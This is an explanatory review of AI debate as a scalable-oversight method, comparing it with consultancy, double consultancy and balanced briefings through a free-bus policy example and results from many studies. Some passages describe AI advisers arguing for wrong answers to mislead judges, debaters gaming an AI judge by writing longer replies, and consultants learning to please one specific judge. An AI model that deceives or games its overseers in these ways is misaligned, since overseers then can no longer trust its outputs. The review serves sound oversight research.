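# Testing AI debate against a single balanced briefing

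## The question and the background it needs

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge, who reads the exchange and decides between them. The judge is usually a person, but sometimes a weaker AI model. AI safety researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. A balanced briefing could serve the same purpose more simply. In a briefing, one AI system writes a single text that sets out the main considerations on every side and recommends nothing. The question is what a debate would add if a judge could read a fair briefing instead. The answer matters most for questions of value and policy, where there are no known right answers to check the judge's decision against.

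### Where AI debate comes from

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. For the simplest tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For harder ones, the person cannot do the task but can recognise good work. For example, few people could steer an oddly built robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed. For still harder tasks, the person cannot tell good work from bad because the flaw in an answer is too subtle to spot. The paper proposes having a second system point out the flaw and letting the first reply, with the exchange continuing until the dispute reaches something the person can judge.

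In a debate, two AI systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge reads everything and names a winner, and training rewards each system only for winning. Irving and colleagues illustrated this with a choice of holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali leads at first because it sounds warmer. The first system then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller sees only the line of argument that decides the choice, not a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali.

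The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in such a game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy. They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a program with only a modest amount of time. Alone, it can settle problems that are quick to solve (the class P). If one powerful adviser gives it an answer with evidence, it can settle problems whose answers are quick to check (NP). If two powerful opponents take turns before it and both play perfectly, it can settle anything in PSPACE, the problems a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP. A single summary is arguably closest to the NP case, because one author writes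 one text and the judge checks it as well as possible, so there is a theoretical reason to expect debate to add something. But Irving and colleagues called this only an analogy, and real systems do not play perfectly.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw six pixels of each picture. Given random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest system and a lying one took turns revealing pixels, and the liar had to commit to its false digit in advance, the judge chose the correct digit 88.9% of the time. Random pixels are a weak baseline, and in the debate the judge had two digits to choose between instead of ten. The experiment didn't test the equivalent of a balanced briefing, in which one honest helper would pick six pixels to inform the judge.

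### One debate from start to finish

In the original proposal, the two systems may choose what to argue, and may even agree. Most later experiments assign them opposite answers, so one debater has to defend the wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran such debates on questions about science fiction stories that the debaters, but not the judge, had read. In their main experiment, human debaters stood in for future AI systems.

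A random draw gave one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge read the question and wrote down a starting probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that the judge and the two debaters took turns. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, and a debater could use up to 250 of them for verbatim quotations from the story. At each turn the judge revised the probabilities and chose whether to continue or stop. The last set of probabilities was the verdict. The judge learned about the story only from the transcript, which averaged about 1,000 words.

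Michael and colleagues scored the judge's verdict by taking the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer and subtracting 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped at 80% on the right answer after two extra rounds would score about −0.42, while one who stopped at 50% with no extra rounds would score −1. The rule rewards honest probabilities and discourages prolonged reading. Researchers can apply it only when they have ground truth, meaning an independently known right answer.

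### A question with no answer key

Whether a city should make its buses free for everyone is partly a factual question. Nessen (2026), in *Mamdani renews his push for free buses*, reported an estimate from New York City's Economic Development Corporation, which the mayor controls, that the city's 2 million daily bus riders would save a combined $873 million a year without fares. Even this estimate combines last year's recorded bus fares with a guess, which nobody can yet check, that 4% of subway riders would switch to buses. The corporation also suggested that the savings could support 3,900 new jobs, but gave no evidence. The transit agency would lose the money riders save, and state lawmakers would have to replace the lost bus fares.

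Evidence from other places is mixed. During a fare-free pilot on Oklahoma City's streetcar, ridership rose by an average of 71% from the year before, according to Roman's *OKC Streetcar Makes Zero-Fare Service Permanent* (2026). A third of Washington state's transit agencies collect no fares, according to Kozelj's *The Cities Where Riding the Bus Is Free* (2026). But Kansas City has ended its free-bus programme, according to Stepman's *'Free' Bus Program Mamdani Used as Model Ends After Years of Failure* (2026). The cost also varies by place. Hawaiʻi Appleseed's *Funding Free Transit* puts the cost of free buses across Hawaii at $62.4 million a year.

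Even if all of these figures were settled to the dollar, the question would still be open. Nessen (2026), in *Mamdani hasn't made NYC's buses free. Riders stopped paying anyway*, quoted Janno Lieber, who chairs New York's transit agency, as saying that "everybody shares in the responsibility for contributing to this system". Lieber argued that many people who skip the fare can afford it and leave the bill to someone worse off. The same article described Brenda Charles, a 64-year-old from the Bronx who rode without paying on her way to help a homebound friend and said she could not afford the $3 fare every time. Two people who knew every relevant fact could disagree about how much a shared duty to pay should count against relief for riders like Charles, without either having made a mistake.

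So an experimenter can mark a judge wrong for believing that the 71% came from a bus network, but not for answering "yes" or "no". In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran AI debates on moral dilemmas and contentious opinion questions. Because they could not compute the judge's accuracy, they measured how often each debater won. Win rate measures persuasion, and a persuasive debater may leave the judge no better informed.

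The central claim about lying also applies less well here. An advocate who says that riders should pay their share is not lying, and neither is one who says that the poor should ride free. Refutation can correct a wrong figure, but it cannot show that a priority is false. Irving and colleagues recognised part of the difficulty. They thought it easy to doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions, and asked whether arguments could move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. Their holiday example avoids the problem because a single traveller's tastes decide what counts as best, whereas the choice of a bus policy has to take account of a whole city.

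Researchers nonetheless want to use debate on questions of this kind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) listed subjective value judgments among the tasks that most need such oversight, because there is no answer key to train on. Their own experiments, however, used mathematics problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points to a gap in the theory behind current oversight methods. These methods assume that one person can judge each small piece of a problem clearly and correctly, but on fuzzy questions experts are likely to still disagree about some of the pieces.

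### Four ways to inform the judge

To learn what debate adds, an experimenter needs a comparison arm, which is a condition to compare debate against. In the simplest one, the judge gets no help. The most common in this field is consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for a single assigned answer. When the correct answer is known, the adviser is assigned the wrong one half the time. The judge can usually question the adviser but doesn't hear from an opponent. This report is about a different comparison arm, the balanced briefing, which is one text by one author that sets out the main considerations on every side and recommends nothing. A briefing on the bus question might read as follows, much shortened.

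| Condition | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| No help | Should a city make its buses free for everyone? |
| Consultancy, assigned "yes" | Yes. New York's bus riders would keep $873 million a year. Oklahoma City dropped the fare on its streetcar and ridership rose 71%. Nobody should risk a ticket to visit a homebound friend. |
| Balanced briefing | New York's riders would save an estimated $873 million a year, and public money would have to replace the lost bus fares. Ridership rose 71% in one fare-free pilot, on a streetcar. Some people put relief for poorer riders first; others hold that everyone who uses the system should help pay for it. |
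| Debate | The "yes" side opens with the $873 million and the 71%. The "no" side replies that the riders' saving is the agency's loss, and that a streetcar is not a bus network. "Yes" answers that a third of Washington state's transit agencies manage without fares. "No" answers that Kansas City tried free buses and stopped. |

The briefing and the debate share most of their facts, but in the debate each side argues to win and attacks particular claims the other has made.

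### What one might expect of each

The case for debate is that even a careful and honest author working alone makes mistakes and leaves things out, and the judge has no way of noticing what is missing. A dishonest author is a worse problem. An author summarising the New York analysis might well repeat the figure of 3,900 jobs, whereas an opponent in a debate has a reason to check where it came from and benefits from showing that it is unsupported. Each side also has a strong reason to mention whatever the other leaves out because it is awkward.

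Opponents don't always do this. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates in which the judge had chosen wrongly and found that in 46% of them, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Those debaters were human, many of them from a university debate team, and stronger debaters might miss less.

One argument for the briefing is that it can cover more of the subject than a debate of the same length, which uses some of its words on attack, defence and repetition. This matters a good deal for policy questions, where the judge has to weigh many considerations together. Irving and colleagues raised this worry about their own debate proposal, because many judgments require combining different lines of evidence and a debate follows only one. Their remedy was to let one player summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, which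 is close to a briefing with a critic.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argued that debate rewards persuasion, which is not always honest. They had two AI advisers work together to find the exact point on which they differed, and let them change their minds. Judges of these exchanges were right 62.1% of the time, against 49.2% for standard debate. This is stronger evidence against standard debate than for a single briefing, because the cooperative format still used two advisers and the test assumed that they follow instructions and reason reliably. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found a cruder form of the problem when training debaters. Without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the AI judge favoured length.

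A briefing can be slanted even though it involves no opposing debaters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) observes that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it. The $873 million can be truthfully described as "money back in riders' pockets" or as "a hole in the transit budget". Debaters will probably give the judge both descriptions, while a briefing's author may give only one without noticing.

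In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared full debates with a shorter version where the judge saw only a proposed solution and a critic's first response. The short version worked just as well. If the same held for policy questions, most of debate's value would come from showing the judge a second view, which a good briefing might also do. But their judges were AI models, their tasks were mathematics, code and logic, and they were unsure whether the results would transfer to less clear-cut tasks.

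### The comparison that is mostly missing

Published experiments do not settle the question, because most of them compare debate with something other than a balanced briefing. Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. They found that judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges and added a comparison with a judge who answers unaided. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it clearly beat the unaided judge only when the debaters could see a source text that the judge could not. They also warned that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, since the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

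Later work with human judges followed the same pattern. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19, and final accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured people's opinions on little-known scientific and technological developments before and after debate or consultancy. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. These gains on contested topics show that judges do better with two opposed advisers than with one advocate or their own first opinion. But judges might have gained as much, or more, from reading a fair account of the same evidence.

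A few studies come closer to comparing AI debate with a single balanced briefing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared people who used an AI assistant on difficult factual questions with people who had the assistant and also read one argument for each of the two possible answers. The closest study, *Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), gave people two systems for exploring controversial social topics, one that staged a debate among several AI characters and one that retrieved evidence for and against. Eye-tracking and before-and-after questions showed no significant advantage for the debate in attention to opposing views or change of belief, though it reduced bias among people strongly inclined to favour what they already believed. The study compared the debate with retrieved passages that readers had to put together themselves, rather than with a single text by one author.

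## Choosing what debate has to beat

Most published gains for debate are over consultancy, which is easy to beat because the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time and faces no opponent. A fair briefing has neither handicap, so a win over consultancy is weak evidence that debate would beat a briefing.

### Why researchers chose such a weak rival

Michael and colleagues had a good reason for the design in 2023. Developers commonly train AI systems by rewarding outputs that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the system learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. Consultancy imitates the worst case of this, a knowledgeable adviser who sets out to mislead half the time. It also gave judges in both arms of the experiment the same starting point, because they knew before reading anything that each answer had an even chance of being right.

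The 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy came from human debaters and consultants. When the same experiment replaced them with GPT-4, then a leading model, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with AI debate and 80% with AI consultancy. This was partly because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 defended a wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

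So consultancy's score depends heavily on how well the adviser lies. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models write many candidate arguments and kept the most persuasive. As the arguments became more persuasive, judges became less accurate with consultancy and more accurate with debate. If a gap opens up as models improve, part of it will therefore come from consultancy getting worse, which doesn't help someone choose between a debate and an honest briefing.

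The judges' mistakes are consistent with this. Michael and colleagues reviewed the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 52% of them, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Someone writing a balanced briefing may overlook evidence but isn't trying to hide it.

These results are old and come from old models, but Rahman and colleagues in 2025 and Carro and colleagues in 2026 still compared debate with one-sided consultancy.

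### Letting the adviser choose a side

One fix is to stop forcing the adviser to lie. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the adviser choose which answer to defend and training it to be as convincing as possible. If it can make a better case for the right answer than for the wrong one, an adviser that wants to convince will pick the right answer, even if it would otherwise prefer to mislead. Roger argued that researchers should use this as the baseline instead of ordinary consultancy, since it is simpler than debate and debate ought to improve on it.

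Kenton and colleagues tried a version of this in 2024, without the training. They took consultancies they had already run and kept those in which the assigned answer was the one the model would have given by itself. The model's own answer was right on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of questions with no hidden text, and 71% of questions with images. They compared these consultancies with open debate, in which one debater defends the model's own answer and the other must oppose it.

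On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, while weaker judges did worse with debate. But judges found the open consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Debate made them much more likely to notice when the model had picked the wrong answer, though somewhat less likely to accept its answer when it was right.

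Whether debate or open consultancy gives better results can depend on how often the adviser picks the right answer. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that judges using consultancy are right 90% of the time when the adviser has picked the right answer and 20% when it has picked the wrong one, while judges using debate are right 80% and 45% of the time. If the adviser picks correctly 88% of the time, judges are right about 82% of the time with consultancy and 76% with debate. If it picks correctly only 60% of the time, debate does better, at 66% to 62%.

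One of the researchers behind the debate experiments replied to Roger that the even split was meant for measurement, not as a practical way to get answers. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything, and the experimenter learns little about what the judge gained from reading. Another commenter doubted that a judge who reads only one case will reliably find a true case more convincing than a false one. An AI system can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who isn't a mathematician might accept either argument alone, but would have to choose between them after seeing both.

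*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) offers a different way to avoid the weak baseline. It measures how much more reward the adviser earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. This difference can be compared across procedures, including one in which the judge gets no help. But the measure requires a known correct answer, so it can't be used on the question of free buses.

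Consultancy works differently on a question like that, because there is no wrong answer to assign the adviser. Half the judges read a case for free buses, half read a case against, and the difference between the two groups' verdicts measures how persuasive the cases are. Open consultancy becomes a chatbot that gives its opinion with reasons. If that is what people would otherwise use, it is a sensible comparison arm. But the judge still sees only one side, and which side depends on the AI system's own priorities.

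### A ladder of rivals

A better approach is to compare debate with several alternatives, each with one more feature than the last. If judges in every arm answer the same questions, the difference in results between neighbouring arms is an estimate of the added feature's effect.

| Rival | What the judge gets | Ingredient added |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The question and the possible answers | None |
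| Single consultancy | One advocate's case for an assigned answer | Facts and arguments, from one side |
| Ensembled consultancy | One case for each answer, read and scored separately; the experimenter averages the scores | The other side, without direct comparison |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, each written without sight of the other | Direct comparison |
| Debate | Both cases, plus replies | Refutation |
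| Interactive debate | The same, and the judge can put questions to the debaters | Questions from the judge |

Few studies cover more than two or three of these. Khan and colleagues covered four, all except ensembled and double consultancy, using questions about stories that the judge could not read. Human judges scored 60% with no help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%. Both groups gained 28 points from no help to debate, but a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time was enough to give people 18 of those points and AI judges only 6. When researchers use AI judges as a cheap substitute for people, a large apparent benefit of debate may therefore partly reflect how badly those judges cope with a single adviser.

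Ensembled consultancy is the least intuitive arm. Suppose the first of two answers is right. A judge who reads only the case for it gives it an 80% chance of being right. When the judge reads only the case for the second answer, they give that one a 70% chance, which leaves 30% for the first. If these count as two single consultancies, the judge is right once and wrong once. Ensembling averages the two estimates for the first answer to get 55%, so the judge counts as right. The judge reads the same material either way, but averaging cancels out their tendency to believe whoever is speaking, so the stronger case determines the result.

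### Where nine points came from

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, ran four related arms. They again used questions about stories hidden from the judge. There were 433 questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters and consultants were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. In a debate, each side wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. A consultant also wrote two speeches, but without seeing an opponent's.

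The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on verdicts by human judges. Without that training it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Correcting this made consultancy a tougher rival than it had been in earlier work. Averaged over models at different stages of training, the judge's accuracy was:

| Arm | Accuracy | Gain over the arm above |
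|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 4 points |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 3 points |
| Debate | 77% | 2 points |

Of the nine points separating single consultancy from debate, seven were gained before either side replied to the other. Four came from taking account of both cases, even though the judge never compared them, and three came from presenting the cases side by side.

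Even the remaining two points may have little to do with refutation. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models to give one speech each, with no chance to reply, and found that judges were as accurate with these one-turn debates as with two-turn ones. Khan and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues, also found that extra rounds did not affect accuracy.

Debate's lead over double consultancy was larger on hard questions than on easy ones. Arnesen and colleagues called a question easy if an early version of their debater, given the choice, would have defended the right answer. On easy questions the two methods were practically tied, with debate at 82.5% and double consultancy at 82.2%. On hard ones debate led 65.7% to 62.0%. Perhaps an opponent is more useful when the writers are prone to error. But 3.7 points is a small gap, and a study with human judges would need a very large sample to detect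 it.

Refutation may be weak here because judges get little from replies, or because these debaters were bad at replying. A debate that Arnesen and colleagues reproduce makes the second explanation plausible. The question was why a family in a story was travelling together, and one debater argued for missionary work while the other argued for money. In the second round, each accused the other of misinterpreting a character's words and then repeated its own reading, which gave the judge little to decide with.

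Michael and colleagues' experiment with human debaters also gives some reason for caution. Judges rated how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments on a five-point scale, and gave people an average of 2.5 and GPT-4 only 1.6. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Those judges might have done better had they waited. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, but nobody has run the full ladder with debaters who are good at refutation, so for now two points is an estimate of what weak refutation adds.

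### What training against an opponent changes

Arnesen and colleagues were mainly interested in training, where their results favour debate for a reason that has little to do with what the judge reads. They rewarded debaters for winning and consultants for convincing the judge. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, gaining 4 percentage points over the course of training, but did not become more accurate as the consultants improved.

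Debaters quoted 96% more words from the story by the end than at the start. Consultants used 70% fewer quotations, though this varied so much between speeches that it is barely a trend, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speeches repeated their first. Debaters have a reason to find evidence that doesn't apply to consultants, because an unsupported claim looks worse beside an opponent's supported one.

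The researchers also showed the speeches to a different judge, GPT-4o, which had no special training. Debaters who won more often with the original judge also tended to win more often with GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98 between their win rates. The correlation for consultants was 0.51, so they seem to have partly learned how to please the original judge in particular.

The one-turn experiments separate this effect from refutation. With one speech each, a debate and a double consultancy both show the judge two cases side by side, with no replies. They differ only in how the researchers trained the models that wrote the speeches. At the start of training, the two were equally useful. From about halfway on, judges were more accurate with speeches by models trained to debate, and the difference was statistically significant against every consultancy version except the last. So debate's two-point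 lead over double consultancy in the main experiment may also have come from training, as Arnesen and colleagues suggest.

An experimenter who only prompts existing models to write debates and briefings will miss this benefit. That is fine for finding out which kind of text helps a judge more, but it is a serious omission when deciding whether developers should train models by debate. The training method and the kind of text can also be chosen separately, since a developer could train a model against opponents and then ask it to write a briefing.

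### When a critic helped and a second consultant did not

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. In its version of debate, an AI proposer solved a programming or logic problem, an AI critic read the solution and agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. The main comparison was with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

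They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge who approves everything scores poorly on it. If 60.8% of solutions were correct, such a judge would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped on three of their five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In one of the three, which involved code and used open-weight Qwen models as debaters and judge, macro-F1 was 0.692 with consultancy and 0.833 with debate. They then checked whether debate did better only because it used two advisers. In a separate, preliminary run on the same problems, adding a second consultant raised the score only from 0.695 to 0.717, a difference that could easily be chance.

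On a weaker pair of Qwen models, adding a second consultant lowered the score from 0.694 to 0.638. This is weaker evidence for debate than it seems, because debate had not beaten consultancy on that pairing either, so there was no gap for a second consultant to close.

The two studies use the name "double consultancy" for very different procedures. Arnesen and colleagues always had one consultant defend the right answer and another defend the wrong one, and the judge chose between them. Elasky and colleagues had two consultants solve the problem independently and each defend its own solution, and the judge gave a separate verdict on each. Both solutions could be right, or both could contain the same bug, so the judge might not see a case against either. On the bus question, this would be like asking two chatbots for their recommendations and hearing "yes" from both.

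Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first message. On the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only that message and the solution agreed with judges of the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. The critic wrote the message after reading the solution, so it could attack specific mistakes, for example by giving a test case on which a program would fail. This report defines that as refutation, so a single refutation was valuable here and further exchanges added little.

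The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, judges benefited from seeing a case against the answer in front of them, but benefited little or not at all from a longer debate. When a question has two rival answers, an advocate for one can make the case against the other without reading the other side's argument. A faulty computer program has no natural rival, so someone has to read it to find the fault. Policy questions involve both kinds of criticism. An author can explain why riders should pay their share without seeing the case for free travel, but can only point out that the figure of 3,900 new jobs has no evidence behind it after learning that the other side has used it.

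It is also unclear whether this procedure counts as debate. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers' online account of the same project, thought it "sounds like a scaffolded grader" because the critic was free to agree. The researchers accepted that their procedure was not adversarial. This is not a drawback for anyone interested in briefings, because a solution with one critical comment is similar to a briefing that a reviewer has checked, and it did as well as the full exchange.

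### How easily a baseline can mislead

Elasky and colleagues also found that debate's lead depended heavily on how carefully they set up the consultancy arm. Their original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. When they removed these and some related instructions, the consultancy score on the stronger code pairing rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while the debate score hardly changed. Debate's lead fell from 14 points to about 7. With the original instructions and a larger model as the judge, the lead fell to about 3 points, again mostly because judges did better with consultancy.

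The mathematics results in *When does debate help a weak judge* are a starker example. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, macro-F1 was 0.746 with full debate, 0.682 with full consultancy, and 0.750 when the judge saw only the proposed solution, with nobody defending or attacking it. Debate therefore beat consultancy by more than 6 points but was no better than showing the judge the solution alone. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that the consultant's speeches often persuaded the judge to agree when it shouldn't have.

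An experiment that compares debate with a briefing is open to the same error. If its designer tries twenty versions of the debaters' instructions and only one of the briefing writer's, debate may win because more effort went into it. An arm in which the judge gets no help is also worth including, because it can reveal that the debate or the briefing makes the judge's decisions worse.

### Questions from the judge

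At the top of the ladder, the judge takes part and can steer the debaters towards whatever is still unclear. However, Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy whether human judges questioned the debaters or just read a finished transcript. Elasky and colleagues saw no significant effect in early trials with an AI judge and dropped the feature.

These were questions with fixed answers, where every judge needs roughly the same evidence. On the bus question, one judge may want to know what happens to riders who can't afford the fare, and another whether the state would cover the lost revenue. Michael and colleagues recognised that when people bring their own questions to a debate system, the best answer can depend on their situation, values and goals, and that debaters might have to ask about these. So letting judges ask questions could matter more for value and policy issues than the experiments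 suggest. But judges can question a briefing's author just as easily, so if only the debate arm allows questions, any benefit from asking them will be mistaken for a benefit of debate.

### Where a balanced briefing belongs

Double consultancy is the arm on the ladder closest to a balanced briefing, because the judge reads both sides in one sitting and neither side replies to the other. The human readers in *Confirmation bias* who saw an argument for each answer were in much the same position. Arnesen and colleagues' two-point gap is therefore the closest these experiments come to estimating what debate would add to a briefing. The estimate is rough, partly because it comes from reading comprehension.

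Advocates write both halves of a double consultancy. Each picks whatever helps its own side, and nobody then decides which arguments to include or how much weight to give them. If the case for free buses relies on a poor argument, that argument stays in at full length. A neutral author can cut it, or keep it and say that it is weak. One test by Khan and colleagues offers a hint that this kind of editing could help. As Kenton and colleagues point out, judges in that test did better with verified quotations from the story alone than with similar quotations embedded in the debaters' arguments, so the advocacy seems to have made the evidence less useful.

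A briefing can also include rebuttals without staging a debate. The short briefing on buses in the previous section mentions that Oklahoma City's 71% rise in ridership was on a streetcar. In the debate, the "no" side made that point as a reply. A double consultancy would probably leave it out, since the "yes" consultant has no reason to point it out and the "no" consultant doesn't know that anyone has cited Oklahoma City. For both these reasons, a good briefing might do better than double consultancy.

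A single balanced briefing might also do worse. In a double consultancy, each side has an author whose only task is to make the strongest case for it. A single author who finds one side unconvincing may argue it thinly or clumsily without meaning to, and no second author will supply what is missing. Someone writing to win will also probably search harder for evidence than someone writing to be fair. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

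If judges do better with the full debate than with the briefing, an experimenter can test whether the replies made the difference. When debaters write their opening speeches without seeing each other's, the openings already form a double consultancy, so the test only requires one more group of judges to read them without the replies. If these judges do as well as those who read the full debate, the replies were not the reason, and the briefing probably left out or underplayed something that an advocate would have included. A better briefing might then close the gap. If judges beat the briefing only when they also read the replies, refutation added something that neither the openings nor the briefing supplied.

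## What people decided when shown both sides

Debate's two-point lead over double consultancy came from an AI judge answering questions about stories. People might respond differently, since they bring opinions to a question, skim what bores them and sometimes trust chatbots too much. Five experiments gave human readers AI-written cases for both sides of a question and compared the results with those from a page of search results, a chatbot, a single explanation or a one-sided consultant. None used a balanced briefing as the comparison. The apparent value of hearing both sides varies greatly depending on the alternative.

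### Debate against a page of search results

The experiment by Shi and colleagues comes closest to comparing AI debate with a single balanced briefing, because both systems showed people both sides and most of the questions had no answer key. The researchers tracked the eyes of 40 people in a lab, mostly students and all aged 18 to 34, while they explored eight topics, such as whether abortion should be legal and whether the United States should introduce a universal basic income. Each person explored four topics with each system.

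One system was ArgumentSearch, a search engine that finds web articles and shows extracts for and against in two columns. The other, which the researchers built on GPT-4, simulated a round-table discussion. It generated characters with different professions, and each made one short argument per round after seeing everything said so far. Users could edit, replace or delete characters and ask for more rounds.

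Shi and colleagues measured attention as the share of looking time that went to arguments against the reader's starting view, adjusted for the length of the text and the number of characters on each side. This share averaged 54.5% with the search results and 52.4% with the debate, which is no real difference. They measured changes of mind by multiplying how far each person moved from their starting position by how confident they were. Moving one step on the five-point scale with moderate confidence would score about 3, but the averages were 0.47 for the search results and 0.40 for the debate. The typical reader scored zero with either.

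While checking whether the order in which people used the systems affected their opinions, the researchers found that the order didn't matter but the system did. On the scale from support to opposition, opinions shifted differently after the debate than after the search results, by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.0015). Neither system moved people further than the other, but the two seem to have moved them in different directions. One possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote every character's lines, and the researchers acknowledge that they had not tested their system for bias. On a question like free buses, such an effect would matter more than where people looked, because there is no correct answer that would show whether the format had tilted their opinions.

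The evidence for the one result in debate's favour is weak. Participants filled in a questionnaire that measures how strongly a person tends to favour information they already agree with. With the search results, people with a stronger tendency spent less time looking at opposing arguments. With the debate, this pattern almost disappeared, and Shi and colleagues describe the debate as a buffer against bias. But the difference in this pattern between the two systems was not statistically significant, either for looking time (p = 0.085) or for the number of times people's eyes settled on the text (p = 0.15). The pattern also weakened partly because the most open-minded readers gave opposing arguments less of their time in the debate than in the search results.

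The lack of a difference is hard to interpret because the comparison was uneven. Users chose the characters in their debate, and on average they picked nearly one fewer who disagreed with them than who agreed. Those who picked more opponents tended to change their minds more. In the debates that AI safety researchers propose, the judge can't reduce the opposition this way. In some sessions, users picked no opponents at all. The main tests excluded those sessions, along with sessions by people who started neutral. This cut the data from 312 sessions to 225 and left 37 people in the main comparison, too few to detect a modest effect.

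The debate also relied on what GPT-4 had learned in training, while the rival system showed extracts from real articles with links. Shi and colleagues had planned to let the debate characters draw on web searches, but they dropped this after a pilot because it slowed the replies so much that it disturbed the eye-tracking. In interviews, participants said the search results were more trustworthy but hard to read because the documents were very long and contained jargon. People look at dense text for longer, so some of the time they spent on opposing extracts may have reflected effort rather than open-mindedness.

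Many found the debate easier to read and liked hearing from the people a policy would affect, though some complained that later rounds repeated earlier ones and never reached a practical solution. One person changed their view on animal testing after a character pointed out that other technologies can produce comparable data. These strengths don't depend on a debate, because a good briefing can also be easy to read, describe the people affected and mention the alternatives to animal testing. It can also cite sources, which this debate did not. Such a briefing would probably have been a stronger alternative to the debate than the search results were.

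Neutral text and advocacy can affect opinions differently. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with one of three chatbots. Of those who talked to a balanced chatbot, 31% changed their opinion, compared with 59% of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them and 33% of those whose chatbot took their side. Each person had only one chatbot, so this is closer to a consultancy than a debate. A debate gives readers one advocate who disagrees with them and one who agrees, so the net effect could be anywhere between those of the two one-sided chatbots. Changed minds are also a poor measure of success, because by that measure the chatbot that always disagreed would be the best adviser.

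### When the first answer is wrong

Researchers can use questions with known answers to check whether a second argument helps people or merely unsettles them. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people each answered four questions: one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They made a first guess, questioned a chatbot and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's own answer was right on exactly three of the four, and they warned participants that the chatbot was usually but not always right. Before the conversation, half the participants also read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer.

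People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people without the arguments, a difference that could easily be chance. Always accepting the chatbot's answer would have been right 75% of the time, significantly more often than people without the arguments and slightly more often than people who had read them.

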